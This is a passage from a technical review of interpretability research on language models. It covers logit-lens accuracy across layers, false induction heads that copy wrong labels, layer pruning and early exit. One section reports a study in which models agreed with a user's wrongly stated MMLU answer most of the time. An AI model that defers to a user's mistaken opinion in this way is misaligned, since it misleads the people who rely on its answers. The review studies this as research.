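| | Correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, after layer 32 of 44 | Permuted | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| | Correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-J's ten-point gain with permuted labels is clear, but the gains of less than three points for GPT2-XL and less than one for GPT-NeoX are less clear. The result also depends on which layer the model is stopped at. Stopping GPT-NeoX after layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets, two of them artificial.

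Even in GPT-J, the late fall explains only part of the harm from permuted labels. They lower the full model's accuracy by 28 points, but they already lower accuracy by 16 points at layer 16, and removing the later layers can't recover those 16 points.

The extra mistakes tend to follow the permutation. On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the label that the permutation would give, and relative to chance it did so twice as often with 40 demonstrations as with none. The wording of the prompt also matters. On a dataset of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell with 10 of 15 prompt formats, but not with four others. With the remaining format, the model did poorly even when the labels were correct.

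### Heads that copy the wrong label

In GPT-J, switching off only the later attention helps as much as switching off the later layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for what they call false induction heads. These attention heads find earlier demonstrations of the same class as the question and copy their wrong labels. With $C$ classes, the score for head $h$ is

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i \in \text{same class}} a^h_i - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i \in \text{other classes}} a^h_i,$$

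where $a^h_i$ is the head's attention from the question to the label of demonstration $i$. If the classes are equally common, a head that attends equally to every label scores zero. Scores stay low in the early layers and increase around the critical layer. This makes sense, because a head can't match one sports article to another until the model has worked out what each is about.

They ranked GPT-J's heads on an artificial dataset of plants, sports and animals, and set the outputs of the top five to zero. On average across the 14 real datasets, this narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the artificial dataset, the top five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, while for random heads there was almost no difference.

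Zeroing the heads closed 55% of the gap on the film reviews but 15% on SICK, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On average, most of the gap remains, either because other parts of the model also copy labels or because zeroing a head disrupts the layers after it.

These heads resemble the ones that Gao and Gao found, which look up arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Copying the label of a similar example gives the right answer in that task, but when the demonstrations have permuted labels, it gives the permuted label instead of the true one. The late fall in accuracy may therefore be a side effect of a mechanism that the model needs for in-context learning.

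### When every demonstration has the same label

Labels can also mislead by all being the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested this with short descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". Each prompt had eight demonstrations and ended with a description to classify. The main conditions were:

- **Garden path:** all eight labels are "cat", and the question describes a dog.
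- **Control:** the demonstrations have a balanced mix of "cat" and "dog".
- **Nonsense:** the labels are all "foo", or a mix of five words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb".

Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored 0% to 12% on garden-path prompts and 51% to 86% on the control. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. One correct demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect.

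With mixed nonsense labels, the models gave 42% to 67% of the probability to the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the words in the label position as the complete list of possible answers. Liu also argues that false induction heads can't explain this, because there is no single wrong label to copy. But heads that copy from several label positions at once might produce the same spread.

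The layer-wise curve for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, seems to show a reversal. Logit-lens accuracy is about 100% at layers 9 to 11 in both the garden-path and control conditions, but by layer 14 it falls to 0% on garden-path prompts and 49% in the control. Liu takes this to mean that the model computes the right answer and later layers override it.

However, Liu scored only questions about dogs, by checking whether "dog" had a higher probability than "cat". If layers 9 to 11 give "dog" the higher probability whatever the description, they will score 100% without containing any information about the animal. The control makes this a serious possibility, since a model that had computed the right answer would have no obvious reason to lose it half the time when the labels are balanced. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions cancels out any bias in the lens. That may be true of the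 difference between the curves, but it doesn't show that both reach the right answer. Liu also tested the reverse case, with "dog" labels and questions about cats, but reports only the final accuracy. Scoring the cat questions at layers 9 to 11 would show whether those layers produce "dog" regardless of the description.

Liu's patching experiments give better evidence about where the labels have their effect. For each question, Liu stored the attention outputs at the last position in a control run and copied them into the garden-path run. In Pythia-1B, patching layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the control's 44.3%. Of the 560 possible sets of three layers, only one worked better. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89% of the difference between the conditions.

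Three of those five layers, 7, 9 and 10, come before the fall in the accuracy curve, so the labels must already affect the computation there. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the model first computes the right answer and late layers then replace it. In Pythia-1B, switching off the heads that contributed most to the wrong answer didn't help, unlike in Halawi and colleagues' experiment. Other heads apparently have the same effect as the ones switched off.

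### Conflicts without an early right answer

A prompt can also mislead a model without any fall in accuracy across the layers. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models on prompts in which one example conflicts with the rest. In one task, the model must infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which uses a different operation, such as multiplication instead of addition. Across two tasks and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a single bad example reduced accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. When Qwen3-4B changed from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the bad example's operation 81% of the time.

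Trained probes could detect both operations in the early and middle layers. To see when the model could name one, Jiao and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for the operation itself and applied the logit lens. The probabilities of both operations stayed near zero until the late layers and then rose together, so there were no earlier layers where only the right operation was readable. In the last layer shown, the right operation had an average probability of 39% and the wrong one 22%.

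They found two groups of heads that contribute to the errors. Heads in the early and middle layers attend heavily to one position in the prompt and change their output sharply if the example there is bad. Heads in the late layers then reduce their support for the right operation. Switching off five to ten heads of either kind improved performance by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

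A user's mistaken opinion seems to work in a similar way. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens shows little preference between the right option and the user's option in the first ten layers, with or without the opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the model starts to favour the right option without the opinion and the user's option with it.

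The right option never gains a strong lead when the user disagrees with it. The user's opinion changes which answer appears, at about the layer where lettered answers normally become readable in this model. The opinion could still override a preference formed in earlier layers, where the logit lens can't yet show it.

### Late declines without misleading prompts

The last layers often reduce the model's confidence without necessarily affecting its accuracy. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) measured both at each layer in *Calibration Across Layers*. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On MMLU's humanities questions, the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, starts to rise at layer 22 and levels off at layer 26. Calibration error increases from layer 25 to layer 28, then falls through layer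 31. The model is briefly overconfident, and its last few layers correct this while accuracy barely changes.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one way that a model can do this. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, add a large vector $u$ that the unembedding almost ignores, so $W_U u \approx 0$. But the final normalisation divides by the overall size of the vector, $\sigma$, which $u$ increases. Leaving out the normalisation's other details, the logits become

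$$\frac{W_U(h_L + u)}{\sigma(h_L + u)} \approx \frac{\sigma(h_L)}{\sigma(h_L + u)} \cdot \frac{W_U h_L}{\sigma(h_L)}.$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If there are two options and their logits differ by 2, the leading option has a probability of 88%. Halving the logits reduces this to 73%, but the same option still leads. A plot of the right answer's probability will therefore show a late decline that doesn't appear in accuracy.

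Other late neurons can change the order by acting on particular tokens. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that neurons that raise the scores of specific tokens are most common at about 85% of the depth, while neurons that lower them are most common in the final layers. In some Pythia models, the readout also becomes less certain at the end. Lad and colleagues suggest that the late neurons remove features the model no longer needs, suppress invalid tokens or adjust confidence. If they suppress the right token, accuracy falls.

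*LayerLens*, which tracks token ranks through a model's layers, reports that tokens whose rank drops only in the last quarter of the layers are wrong 86% of the time. A late drop may therefore be a warning sign, but this doesn't show that it causes the error. The model may just change its ranking late when a token is hard to predict.

When the demonstrations are correct, accuracy seems to fall only slightly in the later layers. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improves accuracy on most datasets even when the labels are correct. But in the table above, removing the later layers with correct labels changes average accuracy by only −1.5 to +0.5 points.

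The output format can cause a larger fall if answers are scored against the whole vocabulary. Liu tested three models on a choice of four animals without any demonstrations. The models ranked the right animal above the other three on 80% to 95% of questions, but gave it an average probability of 0.2% or less because the prompt hadn't shown that an animal's name should come next. If a middle layer ranks the name first and later layers rank a more natural continuation higher, whole-vocabulary accuracy will fall, but constrained accuracy may not. This may be why Phi-4-Reasoning, which normally writes out its reasoning before answering, is most accurate on the family stories at a middle layer.

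### Does a decodable answer mean that the model knows it?

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a misled model represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. The best evidence for this is their experiment in which switching off five attention heads made the right answer more likely. Switching off heads adds no information to the model, so the misled run must already contain some information that favours the right answer, in a form the rest of the model can use.

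That information may be much simpler than knowledge of the answer. A film review full of praise could raise the score of "Positive" just because words of praise often occur with it. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and gave incorrect demonstrations, the middle layers did no better than chance. They conclude that the meaning of the labels matters, and that the model isn't just learning an arbitrary relabelling. But we would also expect this result if the middle layers contained only an association between the review and a familiar label word.

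It is also debatable whether the final answer is a mistake. If every positive review in the prompt carries the label "Negative", a model that answers "Negative" for another positive review has followed the demonstrations correctly. Halawi and colleagues call the effect "overthinking", which implies that the model should have ignored them. This view is easier to defend for a factual question, where a user's opinion doesn't change the right answer.

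Patching can show which vectors control the answer, but the result depends on where the copied vector comes from. Liu copied attention outputs from runs with "dog" among the labels. This may have made "dog" an acceptable answer again, so it doesn't show that the misled run had ever identified the dog. Wang and colleagues swapped vectors between prompts with and without the user's opinion. In Llama, they did this at the last layer, which mostly exchanges one prompt's output for the other's. None of these studies moved a middle-layer vector from a misled run into a neutral prompt, where the later layers couldn't attend to the misleading text.

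Even without such misleading prompts, information that a probe can read may have little influence on the output. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed attention. The model's written replies caught 65 of the hazards. A probe on the model's internal vectors scored 0.98 at separating hazardous from harmless cases, meaning that it ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time.

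The probe may have benefited from differences in writing style. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a case would score about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model by pushing its vectors from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones. A small push at layer 22 fixed 6 of the 79 misses but lost 6 of the 65 hazards the model had caught. A push ten times as large, at layer 23, fixed 19 misses and lost 4 of the caught hazards. They didn't try larger pushes, which might have fixed more misses.

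## How much accuracy survives when the later layers are removed?

On multiple-choice questions, a language model can often lose about a quarter of its layers, most of them late ones, and keep nearly all its accuracy. When the model writes out a solution in mathematics or code, removing a single layer can sharply reduce accuracy, and retraining the shortened model recovers only part of the loss. How much accuracy survives also depends on whether researchers remove every layer after a certain point or take layers out of the middle, and on whether they retrain the model afterwards.

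### Truncation, layer removal and retraining

Truncation after layer $m$ decodes $h_m$ directly. Layer removal can delete the same late layers but keep the last one, layer $L$. The unembedding then works on a different vector:

$$\text{truncation: } h_m \qquad\qquad \text{removal of layers } m+1 \text{ to } L-1\text{: } h_m + F_L(h_m).$$

The extra term can raise accuracy, because the last layer may turn the vector towards the directions that the unembedding uses. It can also lower accuracy, because the last layer was trained on $h_{L-1}$ and now receives $h_m$. Retraining can recover accuracy lost by removing layers, because the remaining layers can adapt to their new inputs.

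A model can lose very little accuracy when its later layers are removed, if scoring compares only the permitted answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that Qwen3-4B stays within three points of its full accuracy if it stops after layer 25 of 36. GPT-J lost only 1.5 points in Halawi and colleagues' test with correct demonstrations. But Llama-3.1-8B loses 14 to 17 points on three of its four datasets if it stops after layer 18 of 32.

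Truncation does far worse when the model has to produce an ordinary next word. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) decoded Qwen2.5-0.5B at layer 12 of 24. A token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. At most 1.4% of the tokens were acceptable. Adding a trained matrix before the unembedding, much like a tuned lens, raised this to between 61% and 78%.

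The best-known evidence that deep layers are dispensable comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They removed a block of layers and then fine-tuned the rest, a step they call healing. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this and similar studies, and reports that models keep over 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20% to 25% of their layers. The same studies had less success with written mathematics.

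### Removing layers until the answer disappears

Shi and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B. They tracked the average decision margin (the correct option's lead over the best wrong one). In the complete models, this margin turns positive at layers 18, 19 and 30, respectively. They call the layers before that point the silent phase and the layers after it the decisive phase.

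Each step of the procedure removed the layer that changed the vectors least, measured by the cosine similarity between each token's vector before and after the layer. If accuracy fell suddenly, the procedure restarted with a different set of removed layers. It removed mostly late layers first but always kept the last two or three.

Removing layers from the decisive phase shrank the margin but left it positive at the final layer. Once removals reached the silent phase, the margin stayed negative through the final layer and accuracy collapsed. In Llama3-8B, the first 11 layers removed were layers 19 to 29. By the time the twelfth, layer 18, was removed, accuracy on the ARC science questions had collapsed.

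The collapsed models still look intact by one common measure of similarity, which compares averaged vectors. When half of Llama3-8B's layers are removed, the averaged vectors at the last remaining layer most resemble those at layer 24 of the complete model, but the vectors at the answer position most resemble those at layer 9. The collapsed models also tend to favour one option whatever the question, as the complete Llama3-8B does in its first 13 layers.

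Across combinations of model and task, the later the transition came, the smaller the share of layers the model could lose before collapsing. The correlation was −0.96, but the combinations come from only three models, two of which have almost the same transition layer. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a difference between the Llama models and Qwen.

The order of removal also makes the cause hard to identify, because early layers are usually removed last, often after many others are already gone. Shi and colleagues removed just one or two layers from Llama3-8B, which is a better test of whether a layer's position matters. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

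| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 68% | 64% | 75% |
| 17 | 72% | 47% | 57% | 69% |
| 18 | 82% | 65% | 61% | 74% |
| 19 | 83% | 72% | 65% | 76% |
| 16 and 17 | 63% | 50% | 49% | 63% |
| 17 and 18 | 55% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| 18 and 19 | 66% | 51% | 54% | 67% |

Removing layer 17, just before the transition, lowers accuracy the most. But removing layer 16, which is also in the silent phase, does hardly more damage than removing layer 19. Similarly, removing layer 3 and three late layers from Qwen3-4B did not make its accuracy collapse. These results suggest that a few layers near the transition are fragile, not the silent phase as a whole. On three of the seven tasks, including the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, even removing layer 17 made almost no difference.

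Accuracy can stay well above chance even when the average margin is negative. Removing layers 17 and 18 from Llama3-8B pushed its average margin below zero, but the model still answered 55% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. The transition can therefore come later than the jump in accuracy. Treating Qwen3-4B's transition at layer 30 as the earliest safe place to cut would keep five layers that add little to multiple-choice accuracy.

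Accuracy can depend more on which layers are removed than on how many. Truncating Qwen3-4B after layer 25 removes 11 layers and barely reduces accuracy. When Shi and colleagues removed layers from the same model, it had collapsed by the time 11 were gone. Those 11 were layers 2, 3 and 25 to 33, which include the layer where lettered answers become readable. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different questions.

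### Some tasks need more layers than others

When Naim and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, the number it could do without depended strongly on the task. The table gives their results for prompts without demonstrations.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy after removal | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (true-or-false logic) | 77.2% | 76.4% | 11 |
| MMLU | 48.8% | 50.2% | 9 |
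| ARC-Easy | 89.0% | 88.8% | 8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.4% | 77.6% | 7 |
| BoolQ | 85.4% | 85.4% | 7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9% | 73.1% | 6 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 39.0% | 39.4% | 4 |
| MATH500 | 25.4% | 27.4% | 3 |

The model could lose fewer layers on the two tasks that require a written solution than on the others. It could lose 12 on Winogrande, but this result isn't very informative because the complete model scored 54% on its two-option questions, where guessing would score about 50%. On ARC-Easy, the most accurate version was missing layers 19, 20, 21, 29 and 32, so Llama doesn't need its last layer to pick the right letter.

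Some removals raised accuracy. Removing layer 3 raised Llama's score on GSM8K-Hard from 39% to 59%. With eight demonstrations, the complete model scored 61% and no removal improved on that, so layer 3 probably wasn't interfering with the mathematics. Removing it may instead have changed how the model writes out its solution, for example by helping it finish within the 200-token limit.

Removing only the attention parts of layers also lowers accuracy only slightly on tasks with short answers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing up to eight of them lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points in most cases.

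The scoring method can change which layers seem to matter. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in different ways. When they compared the likelihoods of the given options, scores fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

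Song and colleagues also found that retrieval and reasoning depend on different layers. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on looking up the value stored under a key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer had almost no effect. Written solutions to GSM8K depended on middle and deep layers, and in Qwen3-8B the most harmful removals lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. But they scored retrieval by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, so the scoring method may explain part of the difference, as it did on MMLU.

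Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and had the models generate all their answers. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a coding test, while summarisation stayed largely stable. The layers that caused these drops differed between models, and each model had layers whose removal did little damage.

Repetitive or incoherent text doesn't fully explain these drops. Near the worst layers in Qwen and Llama, the shortened models still wrote largely fluent text but made basic mistakes, such as calculating 32 × 6 as 364 or closing a square bracket with a round one. To test arithmetic without a long answer, Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy on this test too.

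### What retraining recovers

Shrestha and colleagues next removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the shortened models on answers generated by the complete models. The table shows how much of its original performance Llama-3.1-8B kept after eight layers were removed by each of two methods. "Least change" means removing the layers that alter the vectors least, the criterion that Shi and colleagues used.

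| Layers removed | Seven classification tasks | Four generative tasks | Summarisation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last eight (truncation) | 84% | 30% | 18% |
| Eight with the least change | 91% | 62% | 86% |

Both versions pick answers well, but the truncated one is much worse at writing text. This suggests that Llama's last layers help produce fluent output even when multiple-choice accuracy hardly depends on them. The two methods did about equally well on Gemma2-2B with the same training data, so the gap doesn't appear in every model.

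Training a shortened model directly on the target task also recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With a quarter of its layers removed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.1% on GSM8K. Training all its weights on solutions to GSM8K's training problems raised this to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the complete model. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the complete model.

Much more training may not restore the lost accuracy either. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half of its layers removed, was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it scored 24% on GSM8K, about half of its baseline. They caution that this isn't a controlled comparison. Minitron's developers also reported better results after additional stages of training.

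Multiple-choice performance recovers more easily. Shi and colleagues removed ten layers from Llama3-8B and retrained it, after which it averaged 85% on seven multiple-choice tasks. Retraining probably did more than repair the damage, because the retrained model scored 88% on Winogrande, whereas models missing only one layer scored about 58% without retraining. With 13 or more layers removed, the average margin was no longer positive even after retraining.

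### Early exit in recent models

Early exit keeps all the layers but skips the later ones for tokens whose predictions already seem settled. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how much computation this could save. They compared each layer's logits with the final ones and stopped at the first layer where the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. A real system couldn't save computation this way, because it would have to run the whole model to get the final logits. For each model and task, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points, measured on 100 questions.

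| Model | MMLU accuracy, full and early exit | Layers skipped on MMLU | GSM8K accuracy, full and early exit | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41%, 38% | 4.69% | 21%, 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54%, 52% | 0.18% | 37%, 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76%, 73% | 0.32% | 85%, 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24%, 24% | 0% | 53%, 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41%, 39% | 0.10% | 54%, 51% | 0.62% |
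| GPT-OSS-20B | 74%, 69% | 7.26% | 61%, 57% | 4.48% |

The figures for skipped layers are already percentages, so Llama3-8B skipped 0.18% of its layers on MMLU, not 18%. The model has 32 layers, so this averages about one skipped layer every 17 tokens. Llama2-7B skipped an average of 1.5 layers per token.

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer fewer opportunities for early exit. The Llama models fit this trend, but GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, skipped more than Llama2-7B, from 2023. Qwen2-7B's result on MMLU is not evidence about early exit, because the complete model scored at about chance level.

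Each model also received a score from 0 to 1, which combines the similarity at each layer with the share of layers that stopping there would save. The Qwen models go against the trend on this score, with 0.36 for Qwen2-7B, 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B nearly matches Llama2-7B's 0.52, although it could skip far fewer layers in practice. GPT-OSS-20B scored highest, at 0.59. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

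Training can make a model better suited to early exit. LayerSkip, a version of Llama3-8B trained for this purpose, scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary model.

Wei and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to rules based on this kind of similarity. A rule that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's would save computation on every token that reached first place early. It would also leave the output of greedy decoding unchanged, provided that later tokens could still use the skipped layers' vectors. Cosine similarity over the whole vocabulary can stay low after the top token already matches, so a rule based on it can make the model run more layers than necessary.

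### Why a letter can settle early when almost no layers can be skipped

Llama3-8B could skip almost no layers even on MMLU, where the answer is a letter. Yet in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, lettered answers become readable at 56% of the depth. Both results can be right because the measures differ. Layer-wise accuracy requires only that the right letter score higher than three others, whereas Wei and colleagues' rule requires the scores for the whole vocabulary to resemble those at the final layer.

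Generating an answer is also harder than choosing it from a list. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same questions after removing half of the individual weights, but no whole layers, from Qwen3-8B. After adjusting for the different starting accuracies, accuracy fell by 21% when the model had to generate the answer and by 5% when it chose among four options.

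In many cases the right answer had dropped only a few places in the model's ranking. Among questions where the damaged model could still choose the answer but no longer generate it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in the vocabulary. That rank is high enough to beat three wrong options, but too low for the token to be generated next. Sampling ten answers per question produced the right one for 56% of questions, compared with 57% before the damage.

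A long answer also gives errors more chances to occur. Suppose each token has an independent probability $q$ of a mistake that ruins the answer. The share of answers of $n$ tokens that survive is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If we accept a 5% loss of accuracy, $q$ can be 5% for a single-letter answer but only about 0.026% for a 200-token solution, which is one mistake that ruins the solution in every 3,900 tokens. Real models can tolerate more differences than this because many changes of wording are harmless, though one wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

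In Kaplan's experiments, three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each answered all 60 arithmetic word problems correctly when they ran in full. He then let them stop halfway through the layers whenever a trained readout gave its top token a probability above 0.7. They stopped early on 55% to 78% of tokens and answered only 10, 12 and 28 problems correctly. In the model that answered 12 correctly, about 87% of the readout's tokens were still acceptable by his measure. Perhaps five of the roughly 200 tokens in a solution carry the answer, so errors on those tokens barely change an average over all of them.

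Mistakes also make later mistakes more likely, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a small model stopped halfway through its layers on every token, its text stayed coherent for a median of only eight tokens. Kaplan retrained the readout on text produced this way. The full model then assigned the output a much higher probability, but the coherent stretch grew by only one token. When some tokens stop early and others don't, the system also has to fill in approximate vectors for the skipped layers, because later tokens attend to earlier ones at every layer.

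However, accumulated errors don't explain all of the damage to arithmetic. After a quarter of its layers were removed, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 96% to 37% on Shrestha and colleagues' arithmetic test, which required only a one-digit answer. Retraining raised it to 74%. The removed layers must have helped calculate the answer or pass it to the output. So even a one-token answer can need layers that a multiple-choice answer doesn't.
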